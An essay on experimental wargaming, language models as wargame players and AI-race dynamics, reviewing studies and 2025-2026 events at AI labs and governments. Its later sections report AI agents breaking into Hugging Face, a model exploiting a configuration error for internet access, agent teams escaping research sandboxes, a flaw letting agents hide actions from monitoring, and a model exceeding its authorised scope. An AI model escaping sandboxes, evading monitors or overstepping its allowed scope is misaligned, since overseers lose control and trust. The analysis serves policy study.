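Organisers who run a game ten times with different players learn how much its outcome varies. To learn what causes the outcome, they also have to change something in only some of the games. RAND's two Cold War Games differed in almost every respect, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

Experimental wargaming uses the same method as drug trials. Organisers recruit many groups and randomly assign each one to a version of the game, keeping the versions identical except for one condition. Random assignment makes it less likely that one version will have more cautious players than another, so if outcomes differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the altered condition is probably the cause.

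Comparing two versions of a game measures the difference between them more reliably than it measures how often players attack in either one. Suppose the scoring rewards aggression and raises the share of games with an attack by 20 percentage points in both versions. If players attack in 30 percent of games under one version and 45 percent under the other, both figures are too high, but the 15-point gap is correct. The gap would also be wrong if the scoring changed how strongly players react to the condition that differs between the versions.

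### Low-yield nuclear weapons in a game and a survey

Some strategists think low-yield nuclear weapons deter limited attacks, while others fear that leaders will find them easier to use. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested these views with SIGNAL, an online game for three players. Each player runs an imaginary country for five rounds and competes for the highest score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping territory. Two of the three have nuclear weapons. These were all high-yield in 209 games, while in another 216 the two players also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Fixed rules settled every move, so no referee could influence the result.

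The researchers also surveyed 208 people on the question. Respondents advised a leader during three crises: a rival's plan for a military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. The percentages in the table follow from the coefficients that Reddie and Goldblum published.

| Measure | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| **Game:** nuclear use in any round | 73% | 73% |
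| **Game:** nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| **Survey:** nuclear use among the recommendations | 33% | 64% |
| **Survey:** nuclear use as the first choice | 9% | 15% |

Only the gap in the third row is statistically significant. In the game, the smaller weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2 percent. The 95 percent range around that estimate runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about 57 percent, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. In the survey, the odds nearly quadrupled. (The article's text gives a smaller coefficient than its table, which would put the 64 percent at about 60.)

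A researcher who had run only the survey would have concluded that small nuclear weapons are dangerous, but part of the effect may come from the survey's design. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the smaller weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. The effect shrank when Reddie and Goldblum counted only first choices. In the game, players also had to give something up to prepare a weapon, and they faced a rival who could retaliate in kind.

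SIGNAL's players used nuclear weapons in almost three-quarters of games, whereas the officials in Pauly's 26 crisis games were reluctant to use them. SIGNAL is a zero-sum contest in which a high-yield weapon destroys six hexagons on a map, much as a bomb in the RAND mathematicians' game subtracted percentages. Its level of nuclear use is therefore poor evidence of how governments would behave, although the comparison between its two versions is sound.

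Players also knew when the game would end. In about 12 percent of the games without smaller weapons, players first used a nuclear weapon in the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. The time limit in Intelligence Rising could similarly affect a team deciding whether to deploy.

### A way into the enemy's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. The teams played online and at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state with an equally strong neighbour. The neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

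The researchers varied two conditions and randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. A team with an "exploit" could launch a cyberattack that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to fire nuclear weapons. A team with a "vulnerability" learned that the neighbour could do the same to it.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
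|---|---|---|
| **Exploit only** | 41% | 21% |
| **Exploit and vulnerability** | 38% | 11% |
| **Vulnerability only** | 28% | 0% |
| **Neither** | 28% | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. Many scholars had expected the vulnerability to be more dangerous, because a government that might lose control of its weapons has a reason to fire them early. The percentages suggest that about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the teams that had it is roughly 1 in 500. Nine teams are too few to show whether the vulnerability reduced nuclear use among teams with the exploit.

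Many players on vulnerable teams said their vulnerability made them more cautious, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. But some of these teams handed launch authority to lower-level commanders or planned automatic retaliation. Both steps make an accidental war more likely, a danger that would be missed by counting only nuclear launches.

In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. This makes the comparison less clear, because some control teams acted as though they had the exploit. The researchers also found, without setting out to test it, that players tend to assume their state has such a weapon. Designers of an AI race game could run into the same problem if they don't tell teams whether they can steal a rival's model.

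No opponent or referee responded to the teams' plans. This kept the situation identical for every team in the same condition, but no team found out whether its cyberattack worked or what the neighbour did next. Like RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, the game recorded what one government would try, but not how another would respond.

### What experts and groups add

The results on expertise are mixed. In SIGNAL, players who reported knowing about nuclear issues had about 26 percent lower odds of using a nuclear weapon first, though this result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. But each additional player in a game who had worked in national security raised the odds of high-yield use by about 40 percent. Reddie and Goldblum tested several personal characteristics against several outcomes, so chance could explain one or two such findings.

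The players in Schneider and colleagues' experiment were more experienced, and 56 percent had worked for at least 15 years. Nuclear and cyber experts used the exploit, as did students. The researchers left a detailed comparison by expertise to future work, so neither experiment explains why officials were more cautious than Stanford undergraduates in the nuclear games of the 1960s.

Even experienced players may not respond to the condition a researcher changes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games in early 2023 with people who had at least ten years in national security. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The level described how far the rival had built AI into its national security work, not whether it was about to deploy a decisive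 system, so the result has little bearing on the end of an AI race.

Deliberation can restrain an aggressive player. One participant in the cyber game reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". But group discussion can also lead to an attack, and an anecdote can't show which happens more often. Individuals used nuclear weapons in 73 percent of SIGNAL games, while teams used them in 9 percent of the cyber game's second scenarios. The two games also differ in their scoring, opponents and length, so deliberation may not explain any of the gap. A proper test would be to give all players the same crisis and randomly assign half of them to decide alone.

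### Racing for small stakes

The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race were less sensitive to risk than the researchers' evolutionary model predicted at its standard settings, but this does not necessarily mean they raced more than it predicted.

The experiment also does not show whether one player's unsafe choice causes the other's, because the researchers didn't assign those choices at random. Both players might make more unsafe choices as the finish approaches, even if neither is reacting to the other. Pairing each volunteer with a program that makes unsafe choices at random times would distinguish these explanations.

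Testing a full role-playing game in this way would take much longer. Suppose the designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to know whether allowing teams to share a victory would make them delay deployment. If the share of games with a delay rose from 5 to 25 percent, they would need about 50 games with the rule and 50 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The 43 games in their published review took almost four years. Language models can play many games in a day, so researchers may be tempted to use them instead of human players.

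### Language models in the players' seats

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in the same game. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they recommended a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 then simulated the teams. A single model usually wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary players, and the researchers ran 80 simulated games for each set-up.

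For 16 of the game's 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less on this measure. After a restrained first move, 65 percent of human teams took aggressive action in the second move, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

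The imaginary players also agreed with each other too readily, even when instructed to discuss their differences. The researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but this did not significantly change the actions of any of the three models. An organiser who gave such models varied biographies would therefore not get equally varied players.

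The longer the discussion Lamparth and colleagues had a model write, the more aggressive its decisions became. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but pushed GPT-4o towards more aggression than the experts showed. The researchers chose the discussion length for their final comparison after seeing these results, so another game might not produce the same level of agreement between models and experts.

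In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that made the move that it was an accident.

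Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme move worse. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

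Payne calls this rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But no people played his game, so we can't tell how much of the rate comes from the models and how much from the rules. SIGNAL's human players were almost as ready to use nuclear weapons as the models were when the rules decided victory by points. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Payne's study is more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it and does not prove that AI will inevitably make crises escalate.

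Some of the models' reasoning came directly from their instructions. Payne counts the argument that "this opportunity may not come again", made in the scenarios about a rising power, as support for a theory of why such powers take risks. But Claude noted when explaining a move that this point was explicit in the scenario. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may account for some of the erratic play that Payne attributes to Gemini's personality.

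The effect of deadlines is the most useful finding for anyone designing an AI race game. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely reached tactical nuclear use and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Running every scenario both with and without its deadline would be an easy improvement, since AI players cost so little to run.

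### People and models at the same table

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a different use of language models. The software can play a side in a free-play game, invent new events and adjudicate moves. In April 2025, six people used it to work out a response to an imaginary geopolitical crisis. Each had an assistant running on GPT-4o, with a temperament chosen from a list that included "Pacifist" and "Aggressor".

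Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. The session tested how people work with AI assistants, not whether the software can predict anything. It suggests that a model could help with Schelling's problem of listing what would never occur to you, but nobody checked whether the new ideas were good.

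The assistants' temperaments affected their advice in this game, unlike the personalities in Lamparth and colleagues' simulated teams. In earlier tests, Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, often favoured negotiation even when its assigned character wouldn't have. A designer who used that model to play both sides of an AI race might see treaties that human players would not have signed, while another model might produce a war.

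### Why a thousand runs can agree and be wrong

Every run of a game involves some luck, such as a dice roll or a model's unusual choice of words. Averaging many runs tends to cancel out this luck, but it doesn't remove a shared error, which skews every run in the same direction, such as a model's excessive readiness to attack.

In a made-up example, real leaders would attack in 30 percent of crises of a certain kind, but a model playing them attacks in 50 percent. If an analyst estimates the leaders' rate from n runs of the model, the typical error is √(b² + p(1 − p)/n), where b is the error shared by all the runs (0.2) and p is the model's rate of attack (0.5).

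| Runs | 95% range for the rate of attack | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 28% to 72% | 23 points |
| **1,000** | 47% to 53% | 20 points |

Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 1,000 removes only 3 points of error and makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. After 20 runs, the true figure of 30 percent still looks possible, but after 1,000 the analyst would rule it out.

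Combining several models helps only if their errors differ. All three models in Lamparth and colleagues' study were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, and to recommend a surge in defence production. Averaging their answers would keep both errors. If one model plays every side and adjudicates, as Snow Globe's design allows, an error about what a cyberattack can do would affect both the decision to attack and the ruling on whether the attack worked.

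Games with human players can also repeat the same error in every session. All 425 SIGNAL games used the same scoring, and the same three facilitators ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Running more sessions would not reveal an error that came from the scoring or the facilitators, because every session would contain it. Researchers have to compare the results with something outside the game, such as the real decisions in Green's forecasting experiments. Nobody has yet made the final decisions in an AI race, so the best available check on a model is to have people play the same game, though the players may make some of the same mistakes as the model.

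Lamparth and colleagues tested whether three conditions affected decisions: the AI weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and China's response. In eight of nine comparisons, a model matched the experts on whether a condition had a detectable effect. This gives some reason to trust models more about whether a condition changes decisions than about how often players make each decision. The support is weak, because five of the eight matches were findings of no detectable effect. Still, designers could run thousands of games with models to choose which rule to test in a hundred sessions with people, and Payne's results make a deadline a good candidate.

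## What laboratories and governments did in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to deploy decisive AI, but companies and governments have made smaller decisions about when to race and when to wait. Most of the revealing ones date from 2026. These decisions can be compared with earlier claims: the findings that Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew from Intelligence Rising in October 2024, and the conclusion of *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

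### A promise to pause becomes conditional

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 and left the promise in both times.

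On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic mainly argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

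This rule closely resembles the 2013 model, in which a leader takes full precautions only if it is far enough ahead. But teams in the model cut corners because they dislike a rival's safe victory, whereas Anthropic says it fears that a rival's AI would be less safe than its own. Suppose a company doesn't mind who wins and expects its rival's AI to work safely with a probability of 0.6. It would rather win with a safety level of 0.7 than take full precautions and lose. The 2013 model leaves out this motive because all its teams take full precautions when there is no enmity, so none has a careless rival to fear. Alphabet's player in the published game of Intelligence Rising did reason this way.

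The policy is evidence of how Anthropic thinks about competition, but weaker evidence than a decision made under pressure. Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, and issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Nobody can know whether the company would have kept its old promise once a pause became expensive.

### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

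OpenAI reported that the delay significantly set back its research. Its new monitoring system added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

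Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

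OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. A rival that had slowed down in response to the pause could have held back during those weeks while OpenAI was already training again. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain applies here.

OpenAI's two pauses are evidence that a company will give up time in a close race, even though no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment. The pauses are more like the earlier ones in the game, which the facilitators said often improved the outcome. OpenAI interrupted training, repaired its systems and resumed, at a time when no rival was about to win the race outright.

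Self-interest may explain much of OpenAI's caution. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster hurts every team equally, but these incidents exposed OpenAI in particular to angry customers and possible lawsuits. Han and colleagues' model fits the incidents better, because an unsafe developer risks losing its own earnings. A firm that pauses to avoid such losses might not pause over a danger that falls mostly on everyone else.

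The pauses were also short, adding up to about 25 days. That is around 40 percent of a two-month lead but only 7 percent of a one-year lead. A company could therefore accept such delays and still refuse one that would make it lose the race.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI came closest to the choice in Intelligence Rising when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. It had planned to release the model to the public in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

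OpenAI held back a nearly finished product because of a specific safety warning, which no team in the 43 games did with radically transformative AI. But OpenAI had much less at stake. It could keep selling a leading model, GPT-6 Astra, while it worked on the next one, whereas a team in the game that holds back may lose everything when a rival deploys. The decision is good evidence that competition doesn't always force a company to release a product, but it is little guide to what OpenAI would do with a system that could end the race.

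Holding a model back from customers also doesn't necessarily slow the race. In Intelligence Rising, a team wins by deploying, but a real laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, drew a similar distinction in September. He thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anyone judging whether a company has slowed down therefore needs to know how it uses its models internally. OpenAI's September pause is stronger evidence of a slowdown because it covered both the training and internal use of its frontier models.

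### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet.

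Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support too. Governments were less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

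Critics at home doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in the lead could well prefer a coordinated slowdown for selfish reasons, because it would stay ahead if everyone slowed equally. Amodei's fear of an accident may still be sincere, since a company can have both motives. But he wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead, so his essay is poor evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

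Actions that a company takes at its own expense are better evidence. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company had also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. It wanted to protect its models better against theft and make their behaviour more reliable.

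Amodei called this delay a precaution and said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay didn't follow a particular incident. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another during testing. Six METR researchers had been working with access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

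Anthropic stayed in the race. Smaller research projects continued, and on November 9 it announced two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Ten days later, its first public sale of shares raised $81 billion. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same.

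In the November plan, Amodei proposed that every company initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one. Anthropic itself planned to experiment with a wait of 14 days. The shorter wait is consistent with a fear of falling behind in a race, although Anthropic may also have wanted a short trial before attempting a longer wait.

It is harder to tell whether precautions in general depend on a company's lead. Anthropic delayed training when at least some observers thought it was ahead, as the 2013 model would suggest. But OpenAI paused twice when, in Karpf's view, it was behind Anthropic. This evidence covers only two companies over a few months, and neither publishes a measure of its lead or of the precautions it has given up.

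### What governments agreed to

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

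Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the next exchange was due by November. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before a crisis. The agreement shows that both governments saw some value in such a channel, but not that the exercise influenced them or that anyone would answer in an emergency.

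Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone develops AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed going much further, with a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's objection that laws are better than blog posts. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which made legislation more likely, but Trump could still veto it.

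Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players' policies were generally reactive and that cooperation usually required governments to step in. The first finding fits these events well, because both arrangements came after the attack on Hugging Face. The second fits less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting in outside evaluators more than two weeks before the accord, without an order from Washington. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller concession than agreeing to limit the pace of development, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination on pace would need government support.

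### The claims compared with events

The table compares ten claims, all but the first from Intelligence Rising, with events up to early December 2026. A claim counts as matched if companies or governments behaved as it describes, contradicted if they did the opposite, and untested if the situation hasn't arisen or the claim can't be judged from public evidence.

| Earlier claim | What happened | Verdict |
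|---|---|---|
| **A leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks** (2013 model) | Anthropic made pausing depend on a significant lead; nobody has measured how precautions vary with leads | Matched by the policy, untested in conduct |
| **Companies advance as quickly as possible** | OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models but also delayed training | Contradicted |
| **Companies urge governments to take AI safety seriously** | Amodei proposed principles for legislation | Matched |
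| **Companies promise safety but neglect it internally** | Evaluators found weaknesses at OpenAI, but both companies also paid for delays | Untested |
| **Cooperation usually comes from above** | OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to evaluators without a government order | Contradicted in one limited case |
| **Government policy is reactive** | The accord and the channel to China followed the attack on Hugging Face | Matched |
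| **The US government concentrates on competition with China** | Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to win | Matched |
| **Teams secretly break agreements to slow down** | No agreement limits the pace of development | Untested |
| **The side that is behind attacks the leader** | Nobody was about to deploy decisive AI | Untested |
| **Nobody delays deploying radically transformative AI** | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not decisive AI | Untested |

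The matches between the games and later events are weak evidence that the games can predict, because much of what they describe was familiar before October 2024. Amodei had testified to the Senate about AI in July 2023. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited cars and social media as technologies that governments were slow to regulate, so a reader could have predicted a late response to AI without a wargame.

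A calculation with made-up numbers shows how little such a match should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the games are a good guide to real behaviour. If a claim has a 95 percent chance of coming true when they are and a 90 percent chance when they aren't, a match should raise the reader's confidence only to 51 percent. If the two chances were 60 and 20 percent, a match should raise it to 75 percent. The second kind of claim is riskier, and nobody has been able to test Intelligence Rising's riskiest claims, which are about attacks and the final deployment.

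Loosely worded claims are also hard to contradict. One case of voluntary cooperation doesn't refute the claim that cooperation "usually" comes from above. The claim that companies advance as fast as they can applied to games in which all research was public. Real laboratories keep much of theirs secret, so even the clearest contradiction in the table is open to dispute.

The race model has a similar problem, although its formula for safety, the lead divided by enmity, is exact. A safety level of 0.2 fits a lead of 0.1 with an enmity of 0.5, but also a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 1. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so a defender of the model could explain almost any amount of caution after the fact.

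Forecasters can do better with Anthropic's decision in January, because they can record their predictions beforehand. The logic of the 2013 model suggests that Anthropic will be less willing to extend its delay if a rival releases a much stronger model in December. A group could also role-play the decision several times and seal the results. Forecasters would need to agree in advance on what counts as starting the training run, since a company could begin a smaller one and call it something else.

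## Adding what games found to race models

In the five race models compared earlier, the side that is behind cannot attack the leader, but losing players in Intelligence Rising sometimes did. Adding this option to a race model takes one line of algebra. The calculation can show when an attack would benefit the runner-up and helps explain why players attacked.

### When a runner-up attack pays

Suppose the runner-up learns that the leader is about to deploy an AI with safety level s. If the runner-up does nothing, its payoff is L = (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity. A follower gets the same payoff by conceding in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the runner-up attacks, it loses c through casualties, retaliation and lost trade. The attack succeeds with probability q, and stopping the leader is worth V to the runner-up. If the attack fails, the leader deploys anyway and the runner-up gets L − c. Attacking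 is therefore worth qV + (1 − q)L − c, which is more than L if q(V − L) is greater than c.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The safety level is 0.6, V is 0.4, and an attack costs 0.1 and has a 50 percent chance of success.

| Runner-up's enmity | Payoff from holding back, L | Expected gain, q(V − L) | Cost, c | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 | Yes |
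| **0.3** | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.10 | No |

Enmity might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 if the leader credibly guaranteed the runner-up's autonomy by promising not to dominate it with AI. An attack would then leave the runner-up worse off even if it cost nothing. With these numbers, that is true whenever enmity is below about 0.67. The runner-up doesn't have to trust the guarantee completely. If its enmity would be 0.3 with the promise kept and 0.9 with it broken, it won't attack as long as it sees at least a 39 percent chance that the leader will keep the promise.

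The calculation holds the safety level fixed, but safety also depends on enmity. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, so a safety level of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.9 imply a lead of 0.54. If enmity fell to 0.3, that leader could take full precautions, and holding back would be worth 0.7 to the runner-up rather than 0.42. With safety fixed at 0.6, the guarantee prevents a war but leaves a 40 percent chance of an AI disaster. It would prevent both if the model let safety rise as enmity fell. A complete model would also have to let the leader respond to the threat of attack, perhaps by hiding its project or deploying sooner.

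The algebra also shows a problem with the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game's victory conditions among the rules relevant to runner-up attacks. Under those conditions, holding back is worth nothing to a player who cares only about winning. With the other numbers unchanged, such a player should attack whenever the chance of success is above 25 percent, whatever the leader promises.

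Yet the facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often required agreements protecting states' autonomy. The rules give no points for autonomy, so some players may have cared about more than winning, or the facilitators may have rewarded such agreements when they narrated the ending. Asking players to write down their reasons before each attack would help distinguish between these explanations.

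According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a state may also attack because the leading companies in a rival country neglect safety. The formula can represent this too. At an enmity of 0.5, an attack is worthwhile if the leader's safety level is 0.3, but not if it is 0.6. This gives the leader a reason to be careful that is missing from the 2013 model. But at an enmity of 0.9, an attack would be worthwhile even if the leader took full precautions.

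### Sabotage and preventive attack in published work

Several writers had already considered attacks on a leading AI project, and most of them started from theories of war rather than games. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and could then secretly corrupt training, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, bomb the data centre, or threaten other targets. They base their case on nuclear history, including plans the United States considered in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme.

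MAIM can deter states only if an attack would be worthwhile for the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attack would probably succeed, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. They also think sabotage could carry little risk for the attacker, since training runs often behave unpredictably and a victim might not notice the interference. *Against racing to AGI* is less certain about both points, because developers might use AI to improve their defences and nobody knows which kinds of sabotage states would be willing to use.

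A guarantee of autonomy partly works against MAIM because it weakens the threat meant to restrain a reckless leader, though it doesn't necessarily remove that threat. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, an attack would still be worthwhile if the leader's safety level fell below about 0.29.

Starting from the theory that states put their own survival first, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about attacks in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival might risk a limited war to destroy the project before it is finished. They also cite attacks by runners-up in the game Intelligence Rising as evidence.

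They think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't tell how far it had got, or believed they had a good enough chance of winning themselves. The calculation above leaves out this last possibility. If the runner-up in the first row of the table had a 30 percent chance of overtaking the leader and deploying an equally safe AI, holding back would be worth 0.22 rather than 0.06, and attacking would no longer be the better choice. But Katzke and Futerman warn that such a close race would leave no time for safety.

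Katzke and Futerman's formal model is a stag hunt in which each state either refrains from building superintelligence or races, with no separate option to attack. On the reading of their payoff table that fits their argument, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. A state should then refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is more than one in nine. This is why they believe that imperfect inspections could sustain a treaty.

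Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by force, because armed forces want the capabilities that a treaty would forbid. The two works therefore disagree about what a state gains by cheating. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 11 rather than 2, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would have reason to race even if it completely trusted its rival.

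The closest formal work to the runner-up calculation is by Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Their model has three steps:

1. State A, which will soon have decisive AI, signals that it won't use the AI to dominate state B.
2. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If B holds back, A gets its AI and decides whether to dominate B after all.

Even if B is sure that A's present leaders mean well, a later government might not. Patell and Guest show that B should hold back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. For example, if domination would be five times as bad as war, B should attack once it puts that chance above 20 percent. Unlike the runner-up calculation, their model leaves out the chance that an attack fails and the risk of an AI accident.

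Patell and Guest adapted earlier models of war and signalling by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, and they cite no wargame. They therefore reached the idea largely independently of Intelligence Rising, though not completely, because they cite Katzke and Futerman on the temptation to start a preventive war.

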